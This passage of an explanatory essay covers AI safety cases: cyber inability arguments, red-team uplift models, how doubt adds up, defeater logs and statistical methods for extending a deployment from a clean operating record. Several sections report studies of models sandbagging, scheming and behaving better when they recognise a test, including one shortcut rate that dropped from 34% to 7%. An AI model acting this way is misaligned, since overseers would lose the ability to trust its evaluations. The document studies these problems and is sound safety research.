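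In an invented example, non-experts solve 10% of the tasks unaided, apprentices solve 35%, non-experts using the model solve 18%, and the model working alone as an agent solves 22%. Both of the model's results are below 35%, so the developer can claim that the model doesn't raise a non-expert to the level of an apprentice on these tasks. If the tasks resemble real attacks closely enough, this supports the claim about infrastructure, which in turn supports the claims above it, up to the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. If an outside programmer later builds better tools around the agent and it solves 38%, the lowest claim is false and the claims above it lose their support.

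The developer also has to show that the testers drew out the model's full ability and that the model didn't sandbag (deliberately do worse than it could).

Capture-the-flag challenges test only known kinds of attack. For new kinds of attack, the template relies on monitoring after release, a plan for revising the safety case and another for taking the model offline. Goemans and colleagues note that harm could occur before the company responds, and that a company has strong reasons not to withdraw a product. They leave both problems to a full safety case.

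They also set no numerical limit on risk, because they think tying test scores to a risk figure would suggest more rigour than anyone can currently offer. The AI Security Institute, in *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, adds that confidence should fall as a model's scores get closer to the threshold. With a threshold of 35%, scores of 18% and 34% both pass, but a reviewer should be much less confident in the pass at 34%.

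### From red-team effort to added risk

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) use numbers in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. Their imaginary developer has an AI assistant that, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The paper defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. Red-team members then try to get useful answers from the protected assistant, and the developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected assistant). This gives a curve for each person showing requests fulfilled over time. The main test doesn't enforce account bans, because they would keep interrupting the search. Instead, the developer tells people when they would have lost an account and adds a time penalty,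 which it estimates with a separate team. It then combines the curves into one trend.

The next step is to estimate how much harm people would do in a year:

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p(t)* *f(t)* d*t*.

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the expected damage from a successful one. The function *f(t)* describes how much time people are willing to spend, and *p(t)* is the chance that an attempt lasting *t* succeeds. The developer calculates *R* without the assistant and again with the protected assistant. The difference is the added risk, or "uplift".

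Red-team effort enters through *p(t)*. Suppose a novice needs to make *r* requests and makes *Q* a day. With an unprotected assistant the work takes *r/Q* days. Safeguards add *E(r)* days, the delay that the red team measured, so

*p*_protected(*r/Q* + *E(r)*) = *p*_unprotected(*r/Q*).

In other words, the novice reaches the same chance of success, but later, and many people will have given up by then.

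The figures in the following table are invented. There are 50 attempts a year, and everyone gives up after 90 days.

| Situation | Days left for useful work | Chance of success | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 90 | 0.1% | 0.05 |
| Unprotected assistant | 90 | 2% | 1 |
| Safeguards cost two days per day of work | 30 | 0.3% | 0.15 |
| Safeguards cost half a day per day of work | 60 | 1% | 0.5 |

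With the stronger safeguards, the assistant adds 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.1 successes a year, or one every ten years. With the weaker ones, it adds 0.45 a year, more than four times as many. The model and the attackers are the same in both cases, so the conclusion depends heavily on how hard the red team tried. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues therefore want the developer to use red-teamers who are more skilled than the novices they stand in for, pay them well for success, and make sure they own no shares in the company.

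The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, but one published way around the safeguards would help everyone at once. To allow for this, the researchers simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. With their example settings, risk took three months to pass the limit. The hypothetical developer keeps testing after release and promises to correct any problem within one month, so it would fix the failure before risk passed the limit.

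They call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Most of those inputs come from expert judgement, as does the evidence that the harmful requests are representative. The method also works badly when a few requests or a few days are enough to do serious harm. This is a problem for the invented coding agent, because a customer who wanted an attack program might need only one successful request.

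### How doubt adds up

A safety case usually needs several claims to be true at once. If the coding agent's case depends on three independent claims, each held with 95% confidence, the chance that all three are true is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.857,

or about 86%. A more cautious method is to add up the doubts. Three doubts of 5% make 15%, so confidence is at least 85% whether or not the claims are independent.

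Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried both methods on a small, seven-part piece of the cyber template. To be 95% confident in the whole piece, they needed 99.3% confidence in each part. With 95% confidence in each part, overall confidence would be about 70%. They doubt that anyone can reach 99.3% on claims that involve predicting the future, and a full safety case has many more than seven parts.

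Being 86% confident in an argument is not the same as expecting a 14% chance of harm. Suppose the coding agent's chance of making an unapproved change to production is exactly at its limit of 1 in 1,000 if the argument is right, and 5 in 100 if it is wrong. The overall chance is then

0.857 × 0.001 + 0.143 × 0.05 ≈ 0.008,

or 8 in 1,000. Almost all of that comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. The developer would gain more by checking its weakest claim than by making the agent slightly more reliable.

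Separate arguments for the same conclusion can raise confidence if they would fail for different reasons. If either of two independent arguments would be enough, and each has a 90% chance of being right, there is a 99% chance that at least one is right. In a 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind considered scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The company argued that a scheming model could do severe harm only if it was as good as the best humans at hiding its actions and also understood its own situation, so showing that the model lacked either ability would be enough to rule out such harm.

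In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) objected that DeepMind hadn't ruled out that the model was sandbagging. If it was, the results for both abilities could be wrong together, and the second argument would add little.

It is also hard to know where a figure like 95% should come from. Barrett, Fox and colleagues had language models play a panel of experts who estimate probabilities. Another team can repeat the procedure and check the reasoning, but that doesn't make the estimates accurate.

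### Recording and answering defeaters

Safety cases usually list each defeater beside the part of the argument it threatens. Goemans and colleagues number theirs to match the levels of the template. One defeater is that evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks the model does badly, so Goemans and colleagues propose having outsiders check the choice. Another is that governments may keep some attack methods secret, so the researchers suggest working with national cybersecurity agencies.

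A developer can answer a defeater with new evidence, a change to the system, or a weaker claim. It can also accept the remaining doubt if it says how large the risk is and who has accepted it. A log for the coding agent might look like this (all entries are invented).

| Defeater | What it threatens | Answer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' scripts may hold production passwords | The claim that code reaches production only through a merge | Scan each customer's scripts and exclude those with passwords | Closed while scans stay clean |
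| Hired attackers tested last month's version | The evidence that the agent can't reach production | Repeat the attacks on the version for release | Closed |
| Testers tried the misuse filter only in English | The step from test results to the claim that the filter works for all customers | Test the customers' other languages | Open, so release waits |
| Approvers may stop reading the code | The assumption that a person checks each merge | Check approval times after release | Accepted for 90 days by a named manager |

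Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest prioritizing defeaters by how likely each is to be right, how much it would damage the case and how much work it would take to resolve. They also want outsiders to look for defeaters, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

Six outsiders spent about a day a week for three months on the DeepMind review, with little contact with the company, and found counterexamples to one of its assumptions. DeepMind had assumed that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, so a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. But in 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million after 45 minutes of erroneous orders. In both cases, ordinary controls failed to stop a mistaken change that nobody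 had tried to hide, and a coding agent could make the same kind of mistake.

DeepMind published its own list of defeaters, which few companies do. But it didn't estimate how much risk they left or explain why that risk was acceptable.

With a reusable template, a developer can start from defeaters that others have already found. Templates also make cases easier to compare, because teams can otherwise mean different things by the same term. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* gives "robustness claim" as an example. Its templates come with patterns for recurring problems, such as judging a system when there is no agreed right answer, or keeping a case up to date as the model changes.

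Reuse would help companies that build products on someone else's model. In their study of the fictional robot maker, Barrett and colleagues concluded that such companies need a safety case for the model itself to use as part of their own, and that frontier developers don't currently supply one. The risk with templates is that a developer may fill in every box without asking what is missing. The cyber template, for example, includes the unsupported assumption that weak testing and sandbagging are the only important reasons for a misleadingly low score.

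### What tests before release can miss

Testers may underestimate how capable a model is. Goemans and colleagues describe the most demanding standard, in which testers improve the prompts, add tools and train the model on examples of success, stopping only when no known method is likely to bring a large improvement. Even then, other people may have better methods that they keep secret, and a hostile government may have better training examples. The usual remedy is again a safety margin, with the threshold set well below the dangerous level.

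Tests may also be too unlike real use. The DeepMind reviewers thought the results moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on DeepMind's own stealth tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the stealth that matters in deployment. DeepMind hadn't said whether the case covered the bare model or a version with tools and long-term memory. It also hadn't said whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. Without a defined operating region, nobody can judge whether the tests resemble it.

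The reviewers also asked how long the case was supposed to stay valid. Some of the abilities that the model lacks, according to the case, are useful in a product, so the company will be trying to improve them. The reviewers recommend that a safety case list the observations that would invalidate it.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave better in tests than in use. Britain's AI Security Institute studied this in Claude Opus 4.6, released early in 2026, and Anthropic included the results in the system card. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the model correctly identified tests 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor, but mentioned that it was being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Reading what a model writes is therefore becoming a poor way to tell whether it has recognised a test.

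For the November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also used software that reads a model's internal activity to check transcripts of automated behaviour tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that in 43% of the transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let this affect a real choice. The figures for earlier models were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures aren't comparable with the 80% for Opus 4.6, which measures something different. cheema mainly criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Reviewers need this information to judge how far to discount the test results.

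A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating, and the model took a shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line only reduced Fable 5.1's rate from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the result very tentative. But if a developer measured 7% in its tests and customers got 34%, the safety case would understate the rate of shortcuts almost fivefold.

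Marius Hobbhahn described a more direct experiment in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. A model misbehaved covertly more often when researchers removed the passages in which it reasoned that it might be in a test, and less often when they inserted such passages. The effect was clear but partial, so other factors also influenced the model's behaviour.

A model's ability to recognise tests most weakens trustworthiness arguments, because their main evidence is good behaviour in tests. It can also undermine an inability argument if the model deliberately underperforms, though in 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought that models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of doing so. Safeguards arguments are less exposed, because a separate filter or an account ban works the same way whether or not the model suspects a test. But they often count the model's own refusals among the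 safeguards. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues set the problem aside partly because models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. That reason looks weaker after the 2026 results. Their other reason, that a model with bad goals of its own would probably not want to help novices, still seems sound for the kind of harm they studied.

In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low". The company cites greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

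The coding agent's developer can check permissions and the merge rule without relying on the model's behaviour. For the rest of the safety case, the developer can build tests from real customer tasks, which should be harder for the model to recognise as tests, and compare the results with records of live use after release.

### The objection from safety engineering

In a March 2026 critique, Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have borrowed the safety case's name without most of the engineering behind it. Their most important complaint is that the arguments come only at the end of development. They also complain that researchers in much of the AI literature start with a dangerous capability and look for tests to show that the model lacks it. In ordinary safety engineering, people first identify hazards, then try to remove them, then reduce the risk from those they can't remove,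 and record who accepts the remaining risk. The safety case grows out of that work.

The critics also fault the cyber template for supporting its claim about new kinds of attack directly with evidence, without an argument to explain why that evidence is enough. Clymer and colleagues recommended in 2024 that reviewers read a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. The critics reply that Britain's Ministry of Defence had already considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. They also object to a proposal for separate safety cases for different stages, such as a "pretraining safety case", because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another.

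Their alternative is to argue, for each hazardous event, that the developer controlled it during development, at deployment and afterwards. For example, a model may learn about biological weapons because its training data is too large to clean completely. The developer trains it with human feedback to refuse dangerous requests, adds further training for the cases that remain, and has a named person accept the risk that is left.

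The researchers never presented these AI examples as complete. Buhl and colleagues wrote that they didn't claim their sketch would be sufficient or sound. Goemans and colleagues said that a full safety case for a frontier model didn't seem feasible yet, and offered a template for one part of it. The AI Security Institute said that a full case would also have to cover matters such as safety culture and staff training. Some of the work does continue after deployment, as in the promise to keep testing safeguards and to correct problems within a month.

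AI developers find out what a model can do only after training it, so a safety case for a model has to rely more on tests of the finished product than one for an aircraft engine does. In the critics' example, a developer can record that it trained a model to refuse questions about weapons, but it needs tests to find out whether the training worked.

This defence works for researchers who publish a partial template, but not for a company that relies on one to justify releasing a model. The DeepMind review supports the critics, because the published case included neither a hazard analysis nor evidence about how the company manages safety. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research, and they thought its gaps were typical of the field. The critics seem right that developers should do the earlier engineering work, though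 testing will still be just as necessary.

For the coding agent, the developer could record why it refused the agent access to production, which hazard each safeguard addresses, and what it changed after each failed test.

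## How safe operation justifies a longer or wider permission

When the coding agent's first 90 days end without a serious incident, its developer will want a renewal, and probably permission to serve more customers. The reviewer then has to decide how much future operation the clean record justifies. Statisticians have worked on this question for decades, mainly for software in nuclear plants and aircraft, and more recently for driverless cars.

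### Counting trials without a failure

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent. It then gets through *n* trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A system that fails once in 1,000 trials has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000. So if 3,000 trials produce no failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. For any small *p*, the number of clean trials that gives 95% confidence is

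*n* = ln(20)/*p* ≈ 3/*p*.

For 99% confidence, the test requires about 4.6/*p* trials without a failure, where *p* is the maximum acceptable failure rate per trial. The confidence level describes how strict the test is, not how likely the system is to be safe. At 95% confidence, a system right at the limit would pass only 5% of the time.

American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car does no worse, a company would need about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, published the mileage figure, and Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) use it as their point of comparison in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Confirming the coding agent's objective,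 a 1 in 1,000 chance of an unapproved change in 90 days, would take 3,000 90-day periods without one, or about 740 years.

The choice of formula can make the task harder still. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that a regulator set an acceptable failure rate for an AI system and the range of inputs to which it applies. The developer then samples the system's behaviour to show that it meets the limit. Their example is an automatic braking system with aviation's limit of one failure in a billion. They suggest working out the sample size with Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average measured on a sample is likely to be from the true average. They don't print the answer, but for 99% confidence and a margin of one in a billion it is

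*n* = ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸,

or 2.3 billion billion samples. The zero-failure rule needs 4.6 billion. At 100,000 requests a day, the coding agent would take 126 years to reach the smaller number and 63 billion years to reach the larger.

Hoeffding's inequality is demanding because it holds for any quantity between 0 and 1, including one that varies as widely as coin tosses. The zero-failure rule is less demanding because failures that almost never happen vary very little. Levy and Perl can't simply use that rule instead, because their method averages estimated probabilities rather than counting failures. They acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative and that a developer could have to abandon a system that is safe enough. At one in a billion, every developer would have to abandon such a system.

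### Adding what the reviewer already believes

The 3/*p* rule doesn't use anything the reviewer knew before the first trial. For the coding agent, that includes the list of permissions and the failed break-in attempts. In Bayesian inference, the reviewer expresses this knowledge as a prior, a set of probabilities for the failure rates the system might have, and updates it as results come in.

In practice, nobody can justify an exact probability for every possible failure rate. Engineers often choose a mathematically convenient curve as the prior, but when the data contain few or no failures, that choice largely determines the result. In conservative Bayesian inference, the reviewer states only the beliefs they can defend, such as "I am 90% sure the rate is below this target", and then calculates the most pessimistic conclusion that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give.

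Zhao and colleagues apply this to driverless cars. A reviewer who is 90% sure in advance that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death, rather than 275 million, to be 95% confident that they are at least as safe as human drivers. A reviewer who is only 10% sure needs 476 million. The method never supports a claim that the cars are more than 100 times safer, however many miles they drive, because the reviewer expressed no belief about death rates that low.

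Much therefore depends on where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at similar systems that passed similar checks and counting how many later turned out to be sound. Expensive verification has sometimes missed serious faults. Early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

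### Operating for a while, then extending

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate the chance that a system will get through a limited future period without a mishap. This is less demanding than proving that its failure rate is extremely low over its lifetime. If the chance is high enough, the system operates for that period, and the new record of safe operation supports a longer period. They call this "confidence bootstrapping". Dynamic certification also extends permission step by step, and aviation regulators did something similar when they let twin-engine airliners fly farther from an airport as their engines proved reliable.

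In the simplest version, the reviewer is 90% confident that the failure rate is effectively zero. That means it is either exactly zero or so low that a failure is very unlikely in the period under discussion. The other 10% goes to some unknown rate *q*. If the system has completed 1,000 trials without a failure, the chance that the next 1,000 will also be clean is

(0.9 + 0.1(1 − *q*)²⁰⁰⁰) / (0.9 + 0.1(1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰⁰).

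The top line is the chance of 2,000 clean trials in a row, and the bottom line is the chance of the first 1,000, which have already happened.

The reviewer doesn't know *q*, so they use whichever value gives the worst answer. A high *q* isn't the worst, because the first 1,000 trials would almost certainly have exposed it. A very low *q* does little harm in the next 1,000 trials. To find the worst value in between, write *s* for (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which turns the expression into

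(0.9 + 0.1*s*²) / (0.9 + 0.1*s*).

The chance of another 1,000 clean trials is lowest, at 97.4%, when *s* is about 0.487, which corresponds to a failure rate of about 1 in 1,400. For the next 10,000 trials, *s*¹¹ replaces *s*² in the numerator, and the chance of no failure is lowest, at 92.7%, when the failure rate is about 1 in 4,000. The chance never falls below 90%, however far ahead the reviewer looks, because the reviewer started with a 90% belief that the system is effectively free of failures.

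*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) solves the general problem, in which the reviewer assigns probabilities to several bands of failure rate. It proves that the worst case always puts each band's whole probability on a single rate, which is why the calculation above can place the remaining 10% on one unknown rate.

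They also explain that even one failure reduces the guaranteed chance of future success to zero, and that no later run of successes restores it. The failure shows that the failure rate isn't zero, which rules out the case to which the reviewer gave 90% probability. The reviewer said nothing about the failure rate in the other 10%, so the system could be one that nearly always fails.

This follows from how little the reviewer was willing to say about the failure rate, though it sounds absurd after something like a million successes. To avoid it, the reviewer also needs evidence that the failure rate may well lie in a low band above zero, for example between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. An upper limit alone isn't enough, because the worst case is then a rate so close to zero that the failure rules it out too.

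The choice of prior matters even when the reviewer specifies more of it. Salako and Muhammad start with the textbook assumption that every failure rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. On that assumption, 4,602 trials without a failure give about 99% confidence that the next 46 will also be free of failures. If they keep only the probabilities that this assumption gives to three bands of failure rate, divided at 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and take the worst case within each band, the same confidence requires 46,861 trials. If one trial fails, the two totals become 9,229 and 52,320. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work showing that, after a developer repairs the fault, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume the repair changed nothing than to restart the count.

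### The confidence horizon

The confidence horizon is the amount of future operation over which the probability of a mishap stays below an accepted limit. If the reviewer accepts a 5% chance of a mishap and starts with 90% confidence that the system is effectively free of failures, the horizon is about three times the amount of past operation. After 1,000 trials without a mishap, the reviewer could approve about 3,000 more.

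The table gives the horizons that Bishop and colleagues calculated for a 5% limit. The last column assumes that new vehicles join the fleet at a constant rate.

| Prior confidence that the failure rate is zero | Horizon, as a multiple of past operation | Horizon in calendar time, as a multiple of time elapsed, for a steadily growing fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 82% | 1 | 0.41 |
| 90% | 3 | 1 |
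| 92% | 5 | 1.45 |
| 93% | 10 | 2.32 |
| 95% | 100 | 9.05 |

A reviewer who begins with even odds can approve only a fifth as much operation as the system has already completed. In the bottom row, the reviewer's prior confidence is close to the 95% they want to reach, so the operating record adds very little. Bishop and colleagues point out that assurance about a future much longer than the past must come mostly from prior belief.

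A growing fleet uses up the horizon faster because it operates more each month. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, the total distance driven grows with the square of time. A horizon of three times the past operation allows the total to quadruple, which happens when the fleet is twice as old. After one year, the reviewer can therefore approve one more year, instead of the three that a fleet of constant size would get. For such a growing fleet, a horizon of *k* times the past operation lasts √(*k* + 1) − 1 times as long as the period so far.

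In one of the paper's examples, five self-driving vehicles operate on a controlled site, such as a mine, for 24 months without a mishap. That makes 120 vehicle-months. With 92% prior confidence, the horizon is five times as long, or 600 vehicle-months, so the same five vehicles could run for another ten years. But if the factory starts adding ten vehicles a month, the fleet will use up those 600 vehicle-months in about 10 months. If the company adds three a month for the first year and then ten, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months. A reviewer can therefore control risk through the rate of growth as well as the expiry date. In another example, a factory quadruples its output after five years. The horizon immediately falls from 7.2 years to 4.5 and takes three years to recover.

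A car for ordinary roads is too complex for anyone to believe it is faultless. Bishop and colleagues suppose instead that a company is 80% confident that its cars will have at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, and that it accepts a 10% chance of a mishap during testing. The fleet can again run for three times as long as it has already operated safely. The company runs one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. If there are no accidents, the fleet has then completed 13 vehicle-months and can run for 39 more, which is 4.3 months for nine cars. At 10,000 kilometres a month per car, this approximation holds for about the first 100 vehicle-months. After that, even the low accident rate that the company hopes for adds noticeably to the risk.

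### Carrying evidence into a changed region

If a developer wants to use a system somewhere new, the system's operating record may not fully apply there. Regulators often accept all of the record or none of it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives a method for counting part of it.

Their example is a car that has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. Call its unknown failure rate per driving scenario *a* in the old conditions and *b* in the new ones. The reviewer states three beliefs:

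Pr(*a* ≤ *ε*) = *θ*, Pr(*b* ≤ *ε*) = *θ*, Pr(*b* ≤ *a*) = *φ*.

The first two give the reviewer's confidence, *θ*, that each rate is below a small target *ε*. The last gives their confidence that the new conditions are no more dangerous than the old. This is a judgement about the setting, and outside data such as weather records can support it. The method assumes that the car hasn't changed and that it hasn't failed in either season.

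After *m* clean scenarios in winter and *n* in summer, the confidence that *b* is below the required limit *p* is

*C* = min E[(1 − *a*)ᵐ(1 − *b*)ⁿ ; *b* ≤ *p*] / E[(1 − *a*)ᵐ(1 − *b*)ⁿ].

Here E is an average over the reviewer's beliefs, with each pair of rates weighted by how likely it makes the clean record. The numerator includes only pairs in which *b* is acceptable. The minimum is over every prior that fits the three beliefs. The theorem states this as an optimisation problem and does not give an explicit formula for the answer.

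In the numerical example, the target *ε* is 1 in 10,000, the limit *p* is 1 in 1,000 and *θ* is 80%. The researchers set *φ* at 90% because difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. With 200 clean scenarios in summer and none in winter, they report a confidence of 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%. They estimate that 1,000 old scenarios add about as much confidence as 120 new ones.

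That exchange rate is plausible, but the confidence figures seem too high. Suppose the reviewer assigns 70% probability to both failure rates being 1 in 10,000, and 10% to both being just above 1 in 1,000. The reviewer assigns another 10% to a winter rate of zero and a summer rate just above 1 in 1,000, and the last 10% to a car that always fails in winter but has a summer rate of 1 in 10,000. The last possibility is silly, but these beliefs satisfy all three conditions. After the same clean record, they give a confidence of about 85%, not 89.9%. In this worst case, 1,000 winter scenarios are still worth about 160 summer ones, but the confidence starts from a lower level. A reviewer should recalculate the figures before relying on them.

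Zhao and colleagues studied a similar problem in 2020, for a car that moves to a new city or receives new software, and they did get a formula. They drop the separate belief about the new rate. Leaving out a tiny correction for unavoidable failures, their result is *C* = *G*/(*G* + *H* + *J*), where

*G* = (*θ* + *φ* − 1)(1 − *ε*)ᵐ⁺ⁿ,

*H* = (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ᵐ⁺ⁿ,

*J* = (1 − *φ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

*G* is the possibility that the car is safe in both cities, *H* that it is too dangerous in both, and *J* that it was nearly perfect in the old city but is too dangerous in the new one. The record from the old city makes *H* less likely but is not evidence against *J*, so only driving in the new city can rule *J* out.

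Suppose the car has driven 69 million miles in the first city without a death, which was enough there. If the reviewer is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, the car needs no further testing. If they are 99% sure, it needs another 19 million miles. If they are 80% sure, it needs 170 million, far more than the first city required, because in the second city the reviewer has no direct reason to think that the car meets the target.

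### Widening the coding agent's region

The coding agent's developer might ask to add more users doing the same work. Suppose, using invented figures, that the agent handled 100,000 requests a day for its first 90 days, or 9 million in total, and that none led to an unapproved change in production. Suppose also that the reviewer began with 90% confidence that no hidden route to production exists. The chance of handling another 9 million requests without such a change is then at least 97.4%.

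If the company wants 20,000 users, the agent will handle four times as many requests, or 36 million over 90 days, and the guaranteed chance will fall to 94.5%. To keep it at 97.4%, the reviewer could renew the certificate for only 22 days, in which the users would send about 9 million requests. If those days are also clean, the record will have doubled and the next renewal can last about 45 days.

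None of these figures comes close to the agent's objective, which allows only a 1 in 1,000 chance of an unapproved change. If the initial probability of a hidden route is small, 90 clean days reduce the risk over the next 90 days to about a quarter of that probability. To meet the objective, the reviewer would therefore need to start with a probability of 4 in 1,000, or 99.6% confidence that no hidden route exists. Most of that confidence has to come from the permissions and the design.

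The developer might also ask to add a new kind of work. Suppose the agent has written only web software, and the company now wants it to write accounting software. Specialists audited 2,000 finished web tasks and found no serious security flaw. The reviewer was initially 95% confident that the flaw rate for web software was at most 1 in 10,000, and wants to be 95% confident that the rate for accounting software is below 1 in 1,000. Zhao and colleagues' formula gives these results.

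| Confidence that accounting software is no riskier | Clean audits needed on accounting software |
|---|---|
| 97% | None |
| 90% | About 1,200 |
| 80% | About 2,100 |
| Old record ignored, 3/*p* rule | About 3,000 |

The reviewer's opinion about how the two kinds of work compare has a large effect, so the company should have to support that opinion with evidence. The company could compare how often each kind of task involves passwords, payments or personal data, much as the Warwick researchers compared winter and summer driving.

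A very long clean record can lower the resulting confidence. If we are 90% confident that accounting software is no riskier than web software, but the agent has not audited any accounting software, 2,000 clean web audits give a confidence of 87%, while 20,000 give only 53%. The longer record suggests that the agent is nearly perfect on web software, so its performance on accounting software could more easily be worse. Zhao and colleagues call this the "too good to be true" case. The remaining doubt is entirely about accounting software, so it makes sense to audit some.

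### When the assumptions fail

These calculations assume that trials are independent, but the coding agent's requests are not. A user may send 20 requests a day from the same repository with the same scripts, so 9 million requests test at most 5,000 customer setups for a hidden route to production. If the danger comes from the setups, shortening the renewal to 22 days doesn't help much, because the agent starts working in 15,000 new setups as soon as the new users join. The horizon should then be a number of setups rather than requests.

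In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) model a reviewer's doubt that trials are independent by allowing each outcome to depend on the one before it. As clean trials accumulate, the guaranteed confidence rises at first but eventually falls towards zero. A very long clean run might mean that the system is safe or that conditions have stayed easy. The more the reviewer doubts independence, the sooner confidence starts to fall.

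The calculations also assume that the system and its use stay the same. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer driving to predict winter driving, and note that a single test vehicle can't sample every region where a future fleet will operate. Frequent updates cause a similar problem, because the record remains usable only if the developer can show that each update leaves the system at least as safe as before. The coding agent's certificate fixes the model version and limits the share of database changes. Without these restrictions, the first 90 days would be much weaker evidence of later safety.

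A record of safe operation is not evidence that a system will withstand deliberate attacks. Levy and Perl exclude such attacks from what their certificate covers, along with inputs outside the certified range. The coding agent's 9 million clean requests came from ordinary use, so they can't be used to predict what an attacker will send. A larger user base also makes the agent a more attractive target, so approving the expansion can itself raise the failure rate.

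Finally, a clean record is good evidence of safety only if audits reliably detect failures. If auditors catch only one serious flaw in five, 3,000 clean audits support an upper limit of 1 in 200 on the rate of serious flaws, not 1 in 1,000. The problem is worse if audits always miss a particular kind of flaw, such as those that appear only under attack, because the record then contains no information about them.

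Even when a failure is noticed, a log that omits its type can mislead reviewers. Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper studies a driverless car's safety monitor, which can fail by raising a false alarm or missing a real danger. When there are no failures, a log that records the type supports the same claims as one that doesn't. After one failure, the two logs can support very different claims. In one example, the monitor fails after about 900 billion correct decisions. To regain 95% confidence, a reviewer who knows the type of failure needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions, while one who knows only that a failure occurred would ask for about a thousandth as many.

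The vaguer log leads to the more optimistic answer because it records only "failure", so the reviewer can go on supposing that the failure was a false alarm. Before the failure, one possibility was a good monitor that hardly ever misses a danger but sometimes raises a false alarm. A missed danger is strong evidence against that possibility. When the reviewer also can't rule out that a good monitor never makes one type of error, no amount of later success is enough.

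If the types are missing from the log, Salako and Muhammad advise calculating the confidence for every possible combination of types and using the lowest. For the coding agent, it would be better to keep the details, because an entry like "task stopped" could mean either that code failed a test or that the agent tried to write to a live database.

### Why a clean record can't rule out a rare catastrophe

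Bootstrapping works best when the system generates many trials and its failures are tolerable. Neither condition holds for catastrophes. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the limit is a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 or more people. By the 3/*p* rule, confirming that limit would take 30 million years without such an event.

Prior belief can't close so large a gap. Suppose a reviewer is 99% sure that a model can't cause such an event, and the model operates for a year without one. The worst-case risk for the following year is about a quarter of the 1% doubt, or 1 in 400, which is 25,000 times the limit. The reviewer would have had to be almost certain before the model was released for the risk to fall to the limit.

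Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini's *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* shows that doubt about the argument also dominates the early risk of ordinary safety-critical systems, as it did for the coding agent. If engineers are 99% sure of a failure rate of one in a billion, but the rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000 if they are wrong, the risk on the next use could be as high as 1 in 100,000. Tightening the claim to one in a trillion would make no practical difference. Safe operation lowers this risk slowly. If a reviewer is 80% sure of a rate of 1 in 100,000, it takes about 1,000 uses without an accident before they can put the risk on the next use even as low as 1 in 10,000.

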